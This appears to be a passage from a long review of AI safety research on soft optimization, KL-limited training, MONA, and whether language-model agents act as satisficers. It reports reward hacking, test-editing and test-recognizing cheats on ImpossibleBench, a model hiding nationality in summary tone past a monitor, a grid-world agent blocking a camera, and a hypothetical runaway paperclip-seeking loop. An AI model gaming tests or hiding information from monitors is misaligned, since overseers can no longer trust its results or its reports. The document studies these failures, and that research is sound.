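This is plausible for small cells but not for large ones. Suppose each outcome is attainable one time in a million, independently of the rest. The agent can then reach a cell of 1,000 outcomes about one time in 1,000, and the bound falls by a factor of 1,000. An agent could probably reach a cell as broad as "the power stays on and nobody gets hurt" in almost any environment. The second theorem also doesn't cover an agent that learns a general concept of harm and applies it to new kinds of outcome, because the cells remain independent. Marklund and colleagues leave other forms of generalization to future work. The disagreement depends on whether designers can convey a compact and accurate account of what they value, which is Yudkowsky's third condition.

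### Goldilocks' Law

Even a proxy that carries too little information can be useful to an agent that doesn't push it too hard. Marklund and colleagues call this result Goldilocks' Law. Their limited agent chooses a distribution *P* over policies to maximize

*λ* × E(proxy reward, under *P*) − KL(*P* ‖ *P*₀)

where *P*₀ chooses evenly among the best uninformed policies. The parameter *λ* is the optimization pressure, and it plays the same role as 1/*β*. However few bits the designer can convey, there is some proxy within that limit, and some *λ* above zero, with which the agent does better than with no optimization. The theorem requires only that the policies in *P*₀ sometimes differ in true value. Under the assumptions of the first theorem, fully optimizing such a proxy ends in catastrophe, so the best pressure lies somewhere in between.

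Near *λ* = 0, the true reward changes in proportion to its covariance with the proxy across the policies in *P*₀, so a little optimization helps whenever that covariance is positive. But a disaster that the starting policies almost never cause has hardly any effect on the covariance, so early gains are a poor guide to when further optimization will stop helping.

The theorem gives no method for finding the right pressure. In the coding example, the best *β* is about 0.55 if a workaround does 100 units of harm and about 0.26 if it does one unit. The proxy scores are the same in both cases, so the designers would need a separate estimate of the harm their proxy leaves out. The theorem also guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists, and the designers' proxy may not be suitable.

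### Setting the limit from measured errors

An earlier proposal, Jeremy Gillen's *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023), tries to calculate the limit. The agent learns a probability distribution over possible utility functions, for example from outcomes that people have labelled. Testing this distribution on labelled outcomes kept out of the training data measures its error for ordinary behaviour. A standard statistical adjustment then turns the measured error into an upper bound on average error, known as a generalization bound.

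As with Taylor's guarantee for quantilizers, concentrating on a fraction *q* of ordinary behaviour can multiply the average error by up to 1/*q*. Gillen's agent considers every utility function consistent with this larger error. It chooses the distribution over policies that has the highest expected utility under the worst of these functions.

If the bound is simply an average error *k*, the best distribution is a quantilizer. With scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, as in the example used for quantilizers, the guaranteed performance is

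100 − 50*q* − *k*/*q*

This is highest at *q* = √(*k*/50). An average error of *k* = 0.5 gives *q* = 0.1, and *k* = 0.005 gives *q* = 0.01. In this example, designers need a proxy 100 times as accurate to justify 3.3 more bits of search. With the kind of bound Gillen uses, the best distribution sometimes also leaves out the very highest-scoring policies because their estimated utility is too uncertain.

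A commenter pointed out that almost any way of restricting a policy, including the KL penalty, is the best answer to some worst-case problem of this kind. Designers would still have to decide which problem they face. Someone replied in the LessWrong discussion that Gillen's bound is intuitively meaningful and that designers could determine it "without just guessing a number".

The number depends heavily on the labels. Gillen notes that people can label only outcomes they can evaluate, and that the bound provides little information about situations outside the training distribution. A workaround nobody has seen may be one of these situations. Gillen also expects the method to restrict capabilities strongly until proxies become much better, which would tempt developers to bypass it. A deceptive model might also pretend to optimize less than it does.

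### When large errors are too common

Two papers from 2024 describe cases in which KL divergence is a poor measure of danger. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is the true value and *X* is an error. Their result depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value *t* shrinks more slowly than any exponential function as *t* grows, and light-tailed otherwise.

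If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting model, then for any target average reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target while its divergence from that model stays within the limit. One such policy raises the total probability of all answers scoring above a high threshold *t* to *c*/*t*. This adds roughly *c* to the average reward. The divergence is small because the policy almost always answers as the starting model would.

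If *c* = 10 and the starting model exceeds *t* with probability 1/*t*³ (a heavy tail), the change produces a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats at *t* = 1,000 and only 0.0003 nats at *t* = 1 million. If the probability is instead e⁻ᵗ (a light tail), the divergence is about 10 nats at both values of *t*.

When the true value is light-tailed and the high scores come from errors, such a policy earns an enormous reward but is no more useful than the starting model. The "catastrophe" in the paper's title is that optimization achieves nothing, which is milder than what Marklund and colleagues mean by the word. Under slightly stronger conditions, an agent that picks at random among answers above a very high threshold gets the same result. Replacing the KL penalty with a satisficer or a quantilizer would therefore not remove the problem.

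Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random text fragments and 16,000 sequences from a chat model, and searched adversarially for inputs with unusually high rewards. One plot was ambiguous, but overall the rewards were consistent with light tails. A policy that used the best input from the search 1% of the time would have moved about 13 nats from the chat model but raised its average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so it does not rule out rare extreme rewards.

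Light-tailed errors are safe only if they are also independent of the true value. If they are, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the true value grow without limit. In one counterexample, mediocre answers have large errors in both directions, while very good and very bad answers have none. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, yet the highest scores all go to mediocre answers with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence explains why true quality fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training on human feedback has worked as well as it has.

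Developers can rule out heavy tails by capping the reward, but this creates other errors. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one. A cap also doesn't always prevent workarounds, since the reward in the coding example never exceeds 2 and the workaround still took over when the penalty was weak. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) treats training on human feedback as the same exponential reweighting that a KL penalty produces. It finds, without relying on heavy tails, that this training can amplify the errors of a reward that is misaligned with true quality.

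### When the starting model only imitates people

The other paper, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024), concerns the starting model. Developers trust this model because it imitates people, but an imitator sometimes does things that people never would. If people never take some action and the imitator takes it one time in 1,000, a trained model can take it just as often without increasing its KL divergence from the imitator, even though its divergence from the people themselves is infinite.

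The problem is worst in new situations, where a careful imitator has little evidence about what people would do. Suppose the imitator considers every computable hypothesis about its demonstrators and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Each hypothesis has a variant that predicts the same behaviour until some unprecedented event, after which the demonstrators pursue reward by any means. If the variant's program is Δ bits longer, it starts with at least 2^(−Δ) of the original's weight.

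With 10 extra bits, for example, this share is 1/1,024. No amount of data from before the event can reduce it, because both hypotheses make the same predictions up to that point.

The imitator must therefore give reward-seeking behaviour some probability after the event, and a trained model can switch to it with a one-time increase of about Δ bits in KL divergence. More demonstrations help very little because, although simple unprecedented events become rarer as data accumulates, the safe KL limit rises more slowly than any computable function that grows without bound.

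Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral, an open language model. A trained agent played a teacher, an untrained copy of the model played the student, and the agent's reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. The team first tried an ordinary KL penalty but could not tune it. Once the agent found a good enough strategy, the penalty was too small to restrain it, and a penalty large enough to restrain it kept the agent from learning anything. They therefore gave each agent a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a whole conversation.

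The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and scored 0.5 out of 1, so a teacher and student who both stayed silent received a steady reward. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few replies, and staying silent after that added almost none. The agent allowed 20 nats of KL divergence also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. When GPT-3.5 compared conversations, it preferred the original model to the 10-nat agent about 85% of the time and to the 20-nat agent about 89%.

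When conversations were longer but the total divergence budget was the same, the share of empty replies stayed about the same for the 10-nat agents and rose for the 20-nat agents, even though the divergence per word was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider total divergence. They also say that their experiments do not directly validate the theory, since Mixtral is not an ideal imitator and a silent teacher is bad but not catastrophic.

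The proposed remedy is a more pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrators and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. If three models put an action at 5%, 2% and 0%, the imitator puts it at 0%. The resulting probabilities can sum to less than 100%, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability. As long as the set contains the true model, which is highly likely with suitable settings, a KL limit relative to this imitator is at least as strict as one relative to the demonstrators. An agent trained under that limit therefore never does anything the demonstrators would never do, even if no rule describes the action.

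However, nobody yet knows how to compute this imitator efficiently, and an agent based on it sometimes has to stop and ask for help. Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent asks less often over time, but they expect any limit of this kind to hold back superhuman performance.

### Rewarding each step by approval

Developers can also limit how far ahead training looks. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action according to

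reward now + E(all later rewards)

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, replace the second term:

reward now + approval now

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An overseer scores each action by how useful it looks for the rest of the task, and later results never affect that score. The agent can still carry out long plans, but it learns them because each step made sense to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues compare this aim to the approval-directed agents that Christiano proposed in 2014.

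Suppose the coding agent edits the settings file in one step, and the tests run in the next. Ordinary training gives the edit credit for the perfect test result that follows. MONA gives the edit credit only for the overseer's approval at the time, so the agent has no reason to make the edit unless the overseer approves of it. If the edit and the test run belong to the same step, MONA offers no protection.

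The team tested MONA in three environments and used the same rewards for it as for ordinary training. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, which poor code could pass. The model trained with MONA earned less reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

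In the second environment, the model had to summarize a loan application and then decide on the loan from the summary alone. It was prohibited from revealing the applicant's nationality in the summary, and a monitor penalized any mention of it. In the artificial data, nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor did not detect this. The MONA model reached roughly the best score possible without using nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.

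The monitor seems to have had little to do with this apparent workaround. In one run the team accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the model still hid the information in the tone. Farquhar and colleagues think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. The experiment is therefore good evidence that reinforcement learning can find a hidden channel, but weaker evidence that a prohibition causes it to do so.

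In the third environment, a simple grid world, an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees the box go in. Agents with a long horizon blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both boxes into the hole for a double reward, but agents trained with MONA did not do this.

Approval has to reflect whether a step looks good to the overseer, without using the step's actual consequences. In the loan task, the team also tried basing approval on what a frozen copy of the decision-maker did with each summary. The hidden use of nationality came back, because the summary could influence the frozen copy too.

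MONA doesn't prevent hacks that fit into one step. In the programming task, the model could still have written code that recognized each test and returned the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making steps no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. The agent still has a reason to mislead the overseer about the current step, and earlier training may have given it goals that MONA doesn't remove.

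How much performance MONA loses depends on how it is measured. Models trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward in both language-model tasks, although their code was better. The larger loss would come from missing good strategies that no overseer understands in advance. The Go program AlphaGo once played a move that baffled experts and later proved brilliant, and a program trained with MONA would probably never have learned it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, whose risks they considered limited.

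Developers can compromise by training the agent over a horizon of a few steps and relying on approval for anything later. In the grid world, a longer horizon made the agent more likely to block the camera, but it also helped when the approval was unreliable. Even with very noisy approval, some intermediate horizon let the agent do the task properly. The researchers could find that horizon because they already knew what blocking the camera looked like.

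## Are present language-model agents satisficers?

Satisficers, quantilizers and limits on training are all attempts to make an agent search less. They would matter less if present language-model agents already searched weakly, as some writers think they do. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* gives a popular version of this view in its title.

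Someone who calls these agents satisficers could mean any of four things:

- The agent follows habits from its training and doesn't compare plans by their outcomes.
- It stops once a task looks done.
- It doesn't hold one goal steadily over a long run.
- It follows the purpose of an instruction as well as its wording.

Of the four, only stopping when a task looks done is satisficing in Simon's sense. But any of them might make workarounds rarer, and each needs its own evidence.

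### Habits instead of plans

Beren Millidge, in *Deconfusing direct vs amortized optimization*, distinguishes two ways of arriving at a good action. A direct optimizer works out the best action afresh in each situation *x*. An amortized optimizer does most of its computing in advance, by learning a function *f* from past situations and their solutions. In simplified form:

direct: choose the action *a* with the highest *U*(*a*, *x*)

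amortized: choose *f*(*x*), where training has fitted *f* to known solutions

A chess program that searches through possible moves is a direct optimizer and needs only the rules and a lot of computing power. An amortized chess player would first have to learn from millions of games. With unlimited computing power, the direct optimizer finds the best move, while the amortized one only gets better at modelling its data. Millidge gives the example of asking a language model for a textbook from the year 2100 that solves the alignment problem. The training data contain no such book, so a better model would just be better at imitating present-day people who guess what the book might contain.

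He therefore expects amortized agents to stay fairly close to the behaviour in their training data. If those data make unsafe behaviour very unlikely, more compute should make the agent safer, and the main risk is that it generalizes wrongly. But an agent that searches little when it runs may still be the product of a lot of search during training.

Alexander Turner made a related argument in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argues that in reinforcement learning, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a person presses a reward button each time a robot puts trash in a can, training reinforces recognizing trash and picking it up. The robot may later learn that the button delivers the reward, but nothing has reinforced thoughts about pressing it. Turner reserves the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that reliably chooses reward over finishing the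 task when it can't have both. He doesn't expect training to produce one by default.

Turner answers the objection that training selects for agents that earn a lot of reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training also selects for agents that reach red objects. He thinks the proofs that reinforcement learning finds the best policy don't apply, because their conditions fail in the real world. For example, they require the agent to try every action at least once, which would quickly kill a real agent.

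Turner's argument gives little reason to expect agents to avoid workarounds, though. If skipping the failing tests earns reward during training, then training strengthens test-skipping, even if the agent doesn't care about reward. Hardcoded answers came to dominate Deng and colleagues' runs in this way. Turner also limits his argument to one family of training algorithms and says he had not yet analysed what changes when training starts from a pretrained language model. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern rejects Turner's claim and thinks reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

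An agent's behavior alone can't show whether it plans. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) distinguishes the objective a system appears to optimize from one it uses in an internal search. Even a bottle cap has an objective in the first sense, that of behaving like a bottle cap, although it does no search.

The habit view fits a single answer from a language model better than it fits an agent that reasons at length. Millidge doubted that powerful search could easily arise within one pass through the network, since a pass has a fixed number of steps. But a model can carry information between passes in the text it writes, and he regarded step-by-step reasoning as a basic form of direct optimization. He expected future systems to be hybrids, mostly amortized, as people seem to be. Commenters added that programmers can build a direct optimizer by calling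 a model in a loop. One also argued that modelling a distribution does not make a system more benign, because almost any behaviour can be described as modelling some distribution.

### Stopping when a task looks done

The most direct evidence on whether models stop early comes from Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They wanted to know how much of its ability a model actually uses, so they compared its score on a task with the score it could have reached:

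goal-directedness = (actual score − random score)/(score with full use of ability − random score)

A value of 1 means the model did as well as its abilities allowed, even if the result was poor, and a value of 0 means it did no better than chance.

The tasks took place in a simulated world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had a random error of about 10%. With five blocks, two picked at random add up to 15 cm on average. If a model measures well enough to reach 17 cm on average but builds towers of only 16 cm, its goal-directedness is 0.5.

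The team estimated what a model could have done by giving it each part of the job separately. For the tower, they asked it to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 towers built by an agent that made the same errors and always chose the two blocks it estimated to be tallest. In other tasks, the model had to build two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes with random interference and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia. The team ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task at each number of blocks.

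Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and the team could not rule out that they were using their full ability. Every model measured each block fewer times when it had to build a tower than when it only had to find the block's height. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and got three readings above 10 cm, which is taller than any block in that world. It wrote that it should probably measure again, but built a poor tower without doing so.

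This looks a lot like an agent that settles for good enough. In the tasks with two towers, some models did not reliably understand that their first arrangement might not be the best without a nudge in the prompt. But a satisficer's effort should depend on its threshold, and the number of measurements hardly depended on which larger task they were for. A habit of hurrying through the early steps of a long job would explain that at least as well as a standard the model was trying to meet. Everitt and colleagues also suggest that developers may have trained the models to keep answers short and finish promptly, in which case the models would be trading the stated goal against another one.

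In one version, the team told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", and in another, it told the model that its answer didn't matter. The encouragement raised the model's score and the discouragement lowered it, but even the encouraged model scored far below what its abilities allowed. The team queried the models in March and April 2025, and several dated from 2024. It left out models trained to reason at length because these often invented the environment's replies, so the results may not apply to agents built on such models.

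*HarnessBank* (2026) found premature stopping in a newer model too. It automatically repaired the harness, the program that surrounds a model and feeds it tasks, without changing the model itself. The model repeatedly handed in work it had not checked, and adding a checking step to the harness fixed this. In four of the six areas tested, however, the main failure was that the model reasoned for so long that it returned nothing, which is not a case of stopping too early.

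### Low standards or weak search

An agent may stop at a mediocre result because it is satisfied or because it can't find anything better. The two cases look the same until the agent's effort or ability increases. The table lists what each kind of agent should do if experimenters change the task.

| Change | Weak searcher | Contented agent |
|---|---|---|
| More time or attempts | Scores higher | Scores about the same |
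| Someone shows it a better plan at no extra cost | Takes the plan | May keep its own |
| A higher pass mark | Behaves as before | Searches longer |

The coding task from the section on satisficing would make a good experiment, since an honest repair passes 97 of the 100 tests and the settings-file workaround reports a perfect result. Experimenters would tell the agent that 95 is enough, then run it with increasing amounts of reasoning and repeat the test with more capable models. A satisficer would keep submitting the honest repair, while an agent that had submitted it only because it hadn't found the workaround would switch once it could find one.

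None of these studies ran that test. Everitt and colleagues came closest, because they measured the models' ability separately and found that the models didn't use all of it. Lack of ability therefore can't fully explain the short towers, but the study doesn't show what the models would do if a better option broke a rule.

Helff and colleagues found that shortcuts became more common with more reasoning effort. A weak search getting stronger could explain this, but so could a satisficer that kept looking until something passed. Their verifier only passed or failed an answer, so a shortcut scored no higher than a genuine rule, and most shortcuts came from tasks where genuine rules were hard to find. The coding experiment separates the two explanations because its workaround scores higher than an honest repair that is already good enough.

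The evidence from numerical search suggests that language models are unable to search well. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) compared three language models with standard optimization programs at finding the best settings for functions and physical problems. Whatever the prompt, the models nearly always proposed something close to the best point so far, even when told to follow a method that balances exploring against refining. This worked on functions with many good low points but failed on physical problems where the best solution was isolated. On those problems, all three models did worse than CMA-ES, a widely used evolutionary algorithm.

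*A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization* (2025) includes a similar test with GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.5. Each model did 60 runs of 200 calls. In 22 of the 180 runs, the model kept returning valid candidates that were no better than before, which never happened with the classical algorithms. The survey attributes the models' poor results mainly to limited ability at numerical search. The models were still searching in the stalled runs, so their failure to improve was not satisficing.

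Designers can't rely on agents being poor at numerical search, because such an agent can still write a line of code that calls CMA-ES, and most workarounds involve no numerical search. A tendency to settle for a good-enough option might outlast that weakness as models improve, but it protects against workarounds only where a permitted option meets the standard.

### Keeping one goal over a long run

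Perhaps agents are too inconsistent to pursue a workaround over many steps. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed in 2023 that as systems become more intelligent, their behaviour tends to become less coherent and harder to describe by a single goal. He later helped to test this with Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They ran each model at least 30 times on the same question and divided its errors into two parts:

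error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance/error

Incoherence is 0 when a model picks the same wrong answer every time, and 1 when its answers scatter but average out to the right one. The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about AI safety.

The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. Harder questions take longer, so the team also compared runs on the same question. The longer half was clearly more incoherent, although about equally accurate. Model size had mixed effects. Among the Qwen3 models, larger ones were more coherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions they were less coherent or no better, though that trend was noisy. In an artificial task, the team trained networks to copy an optimizer step by step. Larger networks cut bias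 faster than variance, so they learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, and a larger one has 0.05 for each. Incoherence is 25% for the small model and 50% for the larger one, even though the larger model has less of both kinds of error.

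An agent can have high incoherence and still use workarounds often. If it uses a workaround in one run out of five, and each such run counts as an error of 1, the squared bias is 0.04 and the variance is 0.16. Variance is then 80% of the total error, so the agent is 80% incoherent, but an operator who runs it 20 times should still expect about four workarounds.

Operators can also remove much of the inconsistency. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. At that rate, averaging 32 answers would reduce an incoherence of 50% to about 3%. Averaging would not remove a mistake that the model makes consistently, such as a workaround it has learned as a habit. It is also usually impossible for actions that an agent can't undo, but the team expects other ways of correcting errors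 to help too. Larger reasoning budgets already reduced incoherence slightly in every model except Sonnet 4.

For workarounds, the study's most important limitation is its choice of tasks. Hägele and colleagues believe that none of the tasks had a seriously flawed objective. They worry that if training rewards the wrong thing, that flaw would cause most of the errors of more capable models, because other sources of error would shrink. Workarounds depend on this kind of flaw. The paper is therefore good evidence that models lose coherence on long, well-specified tasks, but much weaker evidence about how they behave when cheating is rewarded.

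In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta tested whether language models show the unbounded maximization that people usually associate with reinforcement-learning agents. Their BioBlue benchmarks borrow from biology and economics, where more is often not better. For example, an animal needs to keep many quantities within bounds and gains nothing by maximizing one of them.

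*BioBlue* (2025) reports that language models at first seemed to balance several objectives and respect limits. Over sustained interaction, particularly with more than one objective, they drifted toward increasing a single quantity without limit. If this is right, an agent that loses track of its goal isn't necessarily harmless, since it may stop respecting the limits but keep maximizing.

A less alarming explanation is that the model is stuck in a loop, repeating its own earlier output, as language models sometimes do. Everitt and colleagues saw weaker models do this when measuring blocks, and they warned that counting measurements isn't enough to tell such a habit from a deliberate choice. A model that repeats "get more" because it has just written it several times would look like a maximizer without comparing any outcomes. It could still do the same damage as a maximizer if nobody stopped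 it. *Black box interpretability methodology blueprint* proposes experiments to find out when and why the collapse happens, but reports no results.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) offers some mixed evidence. It first tested what an agent was capable of, so as not to mistake inability for a missing goal, and then changed the agent's surroundings. The agent coped with changes that left the task equally difficult, and with tasks that required reaching one goal on the way to another. But irrelevant objects that looked like goals affected its behaviour. The agent clearly held its goal to some degree, but less firmly than a maximizer would.

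*Utility Engineering* (2025) collected models' stated choices over a wide range of scenarios and found that a single utility function fit them better as models became more capable. Although this seems to contradict the idea that models lack stable goals, it is compatible with Hägele and colleagues' findings, because a model can state consistent preferences and still act inconsistently over a hundred steps. It is also compatible with satisficing, because an expected-utility satisficer has a coherent utility function but doesn't require the highest value. A coherent ranking shows what an agent would choose if it searched hard, but not how hard it searches.

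### The purpose behind an instruction

The most hopeful of the four claims is that agents built on language models understand what people mean. *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, by the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, defends a version of it. A language agent, in their sense, calls a language model repeatedly to plan and act, and keeps its goals and plans in ordinary language that people can read. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that such agents behave as if they had beliefs and desires, so people can predict them much as they predict each other. They say their argument works whether or not the agents really have mental states.

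They conclude that language agents ease three problems: rewards that fail to express what designers want, goals that generalize wrongly, and systems that nobody can interpret. This would help with prohibitions because a developer can explain that the tests exist to catch faults, instead of listing every way to avoid running them. An agent that understood this and acted on it would reject the settings file as readily as editing a test. Yudkowsky's third condition, that the agent lacks an adequate account of what its designers value, would then not hold for many everyday rules, and patches would be unnecessary.

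The weak point is the assumption that a model that understands a rule's purpose will act on it. An experimenter could check this by describing the settings-file change to the model in a separate conversation and asking whether the change defeats the rule. If the model answers yes but still makes the change when given the task, it understood the purpose well enough and something else determined the action. If it answers no, the problem is its understanding, and a more capable model might do better.

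When developers use reinforcement learning to train an agent on the task itself, its behaviour is more likely to depart from the goal written in its instructions, because it also depends on what earned reward. In Farquhar and colleagues' loan experiment, the trained model didn't mention nationality but conveyed it through its tone, although the prohibition may not have been the cause. A commenter on Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also worried that the underlying model might be open to attack. A readable goal is less useful if the model that interprets it is unreliable. Christiano had considered the risk of attack for a similar design and proposed remedies with significant drawbacks, but the commenter found no comparable discussion for language agents.

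### Dangerous answers from a system that wants nothing

All four claims are about how the agent thinks, when it stops, how steady it is and how it reads instructions. Veedrac's *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* argues that these character traits are the wrong thing to examine. In Veedrac's story, a developer has a very capable model that only predicts text. The model has no wants, makes no long plans and remembers nothing between questions.

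The developer asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. Asked for a better way, it writes a short script that prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each one, and runs all the code. The developer reads the script and doesn't run it. Veedrac then imagines what might have happened if the developer had run it. Some copies of the model identify that the effort is badly coordinated and write programs to improve it. The programs spread to other machines, the better-organized ones shut down the rest, and the result is a system that pursues paperclips ruthlessly. The model proposed the script because it was a good answer to the question, without having the goal of creating such a system.

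Later the developer forbids the model to call itself, because that would make it an agent. The model replies that the most effective approach is to get another model and ask it for the script. This reply is a nearest unblocked strategy, though the system that produced it has no goal of its own. In Veedrac's account, the danger comes from very good solutions to broad problems, and agents are just a convenient way to carry them out.

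One commenter objected that most highly optimized results are harmless, such as an extremely precise measurement of a piece of wood, which is just a number on paper. Veedrac replied that the measurement is safe because the question allows so few kinds of answer, and that strong solutions become dangerous when the domain is broad. This is close to Yudkowsky's condition that the domain be rich. A sharper critic thought the essay read more like a story than an argument, and denied that finding good plans can be separated from acting, because an agent must keep thinking while carrying out a plan. Veedrac answered that the system in the story also chooses its actions one step at a time, and that being able to think of a good next step is still different from taking it.

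Millidge's account provides another reply. A model that only imitates its data has no particular reason to give answers far better than anything in those data, and the later, catastrophic part of Veedrac's story depends on such answers. The opening script does not, since an ordinary programmer could write it. The script is dangerous because of its loop, which generates many programs and lets the more effective ones take over. This loop is a search that happens outside the model, so limiting how hard the model searches in any single answer does not limit the loop.

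*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a real loop of this kind, on a much smaller scale. The system improved an agent by repeatedly rewriting its instructions and keeping the versions that a judge scored highly. One test case had its label reversed by mistake, so the judge penalized the agent for correctly reporting missing tax clauses. The loop then removed the tax-compliance rules from the agent's instructions, which raised its score but made its work worse. In another case, the system misread the judge's output and promoted a version missing most of its instructions instead of any of the legitimate competitors.

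The outcome would have been the same even if the agent in that system had been a satisficer in all four senses, because the agent played no part in choosing which instructions to keep. In Veedrac's story, the developer reads the script before deciding whether to run it, but a loop that tests and adopts its own changes has no such review unless somebody adds one.

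## What agents do when a rule stands in their way

Suppose a developer tells a coding agent not to edit the tests. The agent might edit them anyway, misunderstand the instruction and edit a file it doesn't recognize as a test, or leave the tests alone and write a program that passes them without doing its job. Only the third case is a nearest unblocked strategy, because the agent follows the wording of the rule but defeats its purpose. Most published rates of "cheating" mix these cases, although stronger search should matter most in the third, where the agent has to look for a gap in the rule.

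### Tasks that no honest program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and alters the tests so that they contradict the written description. In the one-off version, one expected answer is wrong, so a function that should return 2 has to return 3 to pass. In the conflicting version, an extra test contradicts an existing one, so the same call has to give two different results.

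The team made 349 tasks from SWE-bench, which consists of repairs to real software projects with many files, and 103 from LiveCodeBench, which consists of short, self-contained problems. For the software projects, they dropped any task where the original correct repair could still pass the altered tests. They told the agent to prioritize the description and not to modify the tests. An agent that passes must therefore have taken a shortcut that violates the description, so the pass rate measures how often agents cheat.

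On the software projects, GPT-5 cheated in 76% of the one-off tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 cheated in 50% of the conflicting tasks and o3 in 49%, and the average over all eight models was 38%. Models cheated far less on the short problems, where GPT-5's rates under the same strict wording were 2.9% and 1%.

More capable models generally cheated more, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. A simple satisficer with no limit on its effort would cheat more often than any of these models, since it could pass only by cheating. The models often handed in a failing program instead, although some of those programs may have been failed attempts to cheat.

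A model might pass a one-off test because it treats the test as more reliable than the description. Claude Opus 4.1 once cited "backward compatibility" to defend a change that contradicted its task, and Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether it had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task. The conflicting tests are better evidence because no reading of the description makes it correct for the same call to return two different answers.

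### Breaking the rule or getting round it

The models passed the impossible tests in four ways. Some edited the tests, and some made the program return an object that counts as equal to anything. Others had the program track earlier calls and change its answer, or recognize a particular test and return the value needed to pass it. Editing the tests breaks the rule against modifying them, while the other three methods leave the test files untouched.

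On the conflicting software tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their successful cheats. GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods in more than 14% of theirs, so more than 42% of their cheats left the tests alone. If those shares apply to the main results, cheats that left the tests alone account for at least 23 percentage points of GPT-5's 54% cheating rate, but at most 11 points of Claude Opus 4.1's 50%. The two models cheat at similar rates but differ greatly in how often they look for a gap.

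How many of these count as workarounds also depends on which rule is applied. The strict prompt told agents not to edit the tests and not to shape their code around them. A program that recognizes a test and returns the expected answer obeys the first rule but plainly breaks the second.

The team also tried making the tests read-only by restoring the originals before scoring, so that any edits didn't count. This was particularly effective against Claude Opus 4.1, so that model apparently didn't often switch to another way of cheating when editing stopped working. This is weak evidence against a determined search for substitutes, because an agent may not have realized that its edits had no effect. Some models still cheated by other methods. Hiding the tests completely reduced cheating to almost nothing, but also made the models worse at ordinary tasks.

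### Wording, attempts and permission to stop

Zhong and colleagues tried four prompts on the short conflicting problems, all of which forbade modifying the tests. The loosest also told the agent to pass all the tests, which was impossible. The next prompt dropped that demand, but GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85% of the time. The strictest told the agent that if a test contradicted the description, it should stop, explain what was wrong, and not write code to fit the test.

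| Change | Tasks | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest wording | Short problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Strictest wording | Short problems | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
| Stricter wording | Software projects | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter wording | Software projects | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
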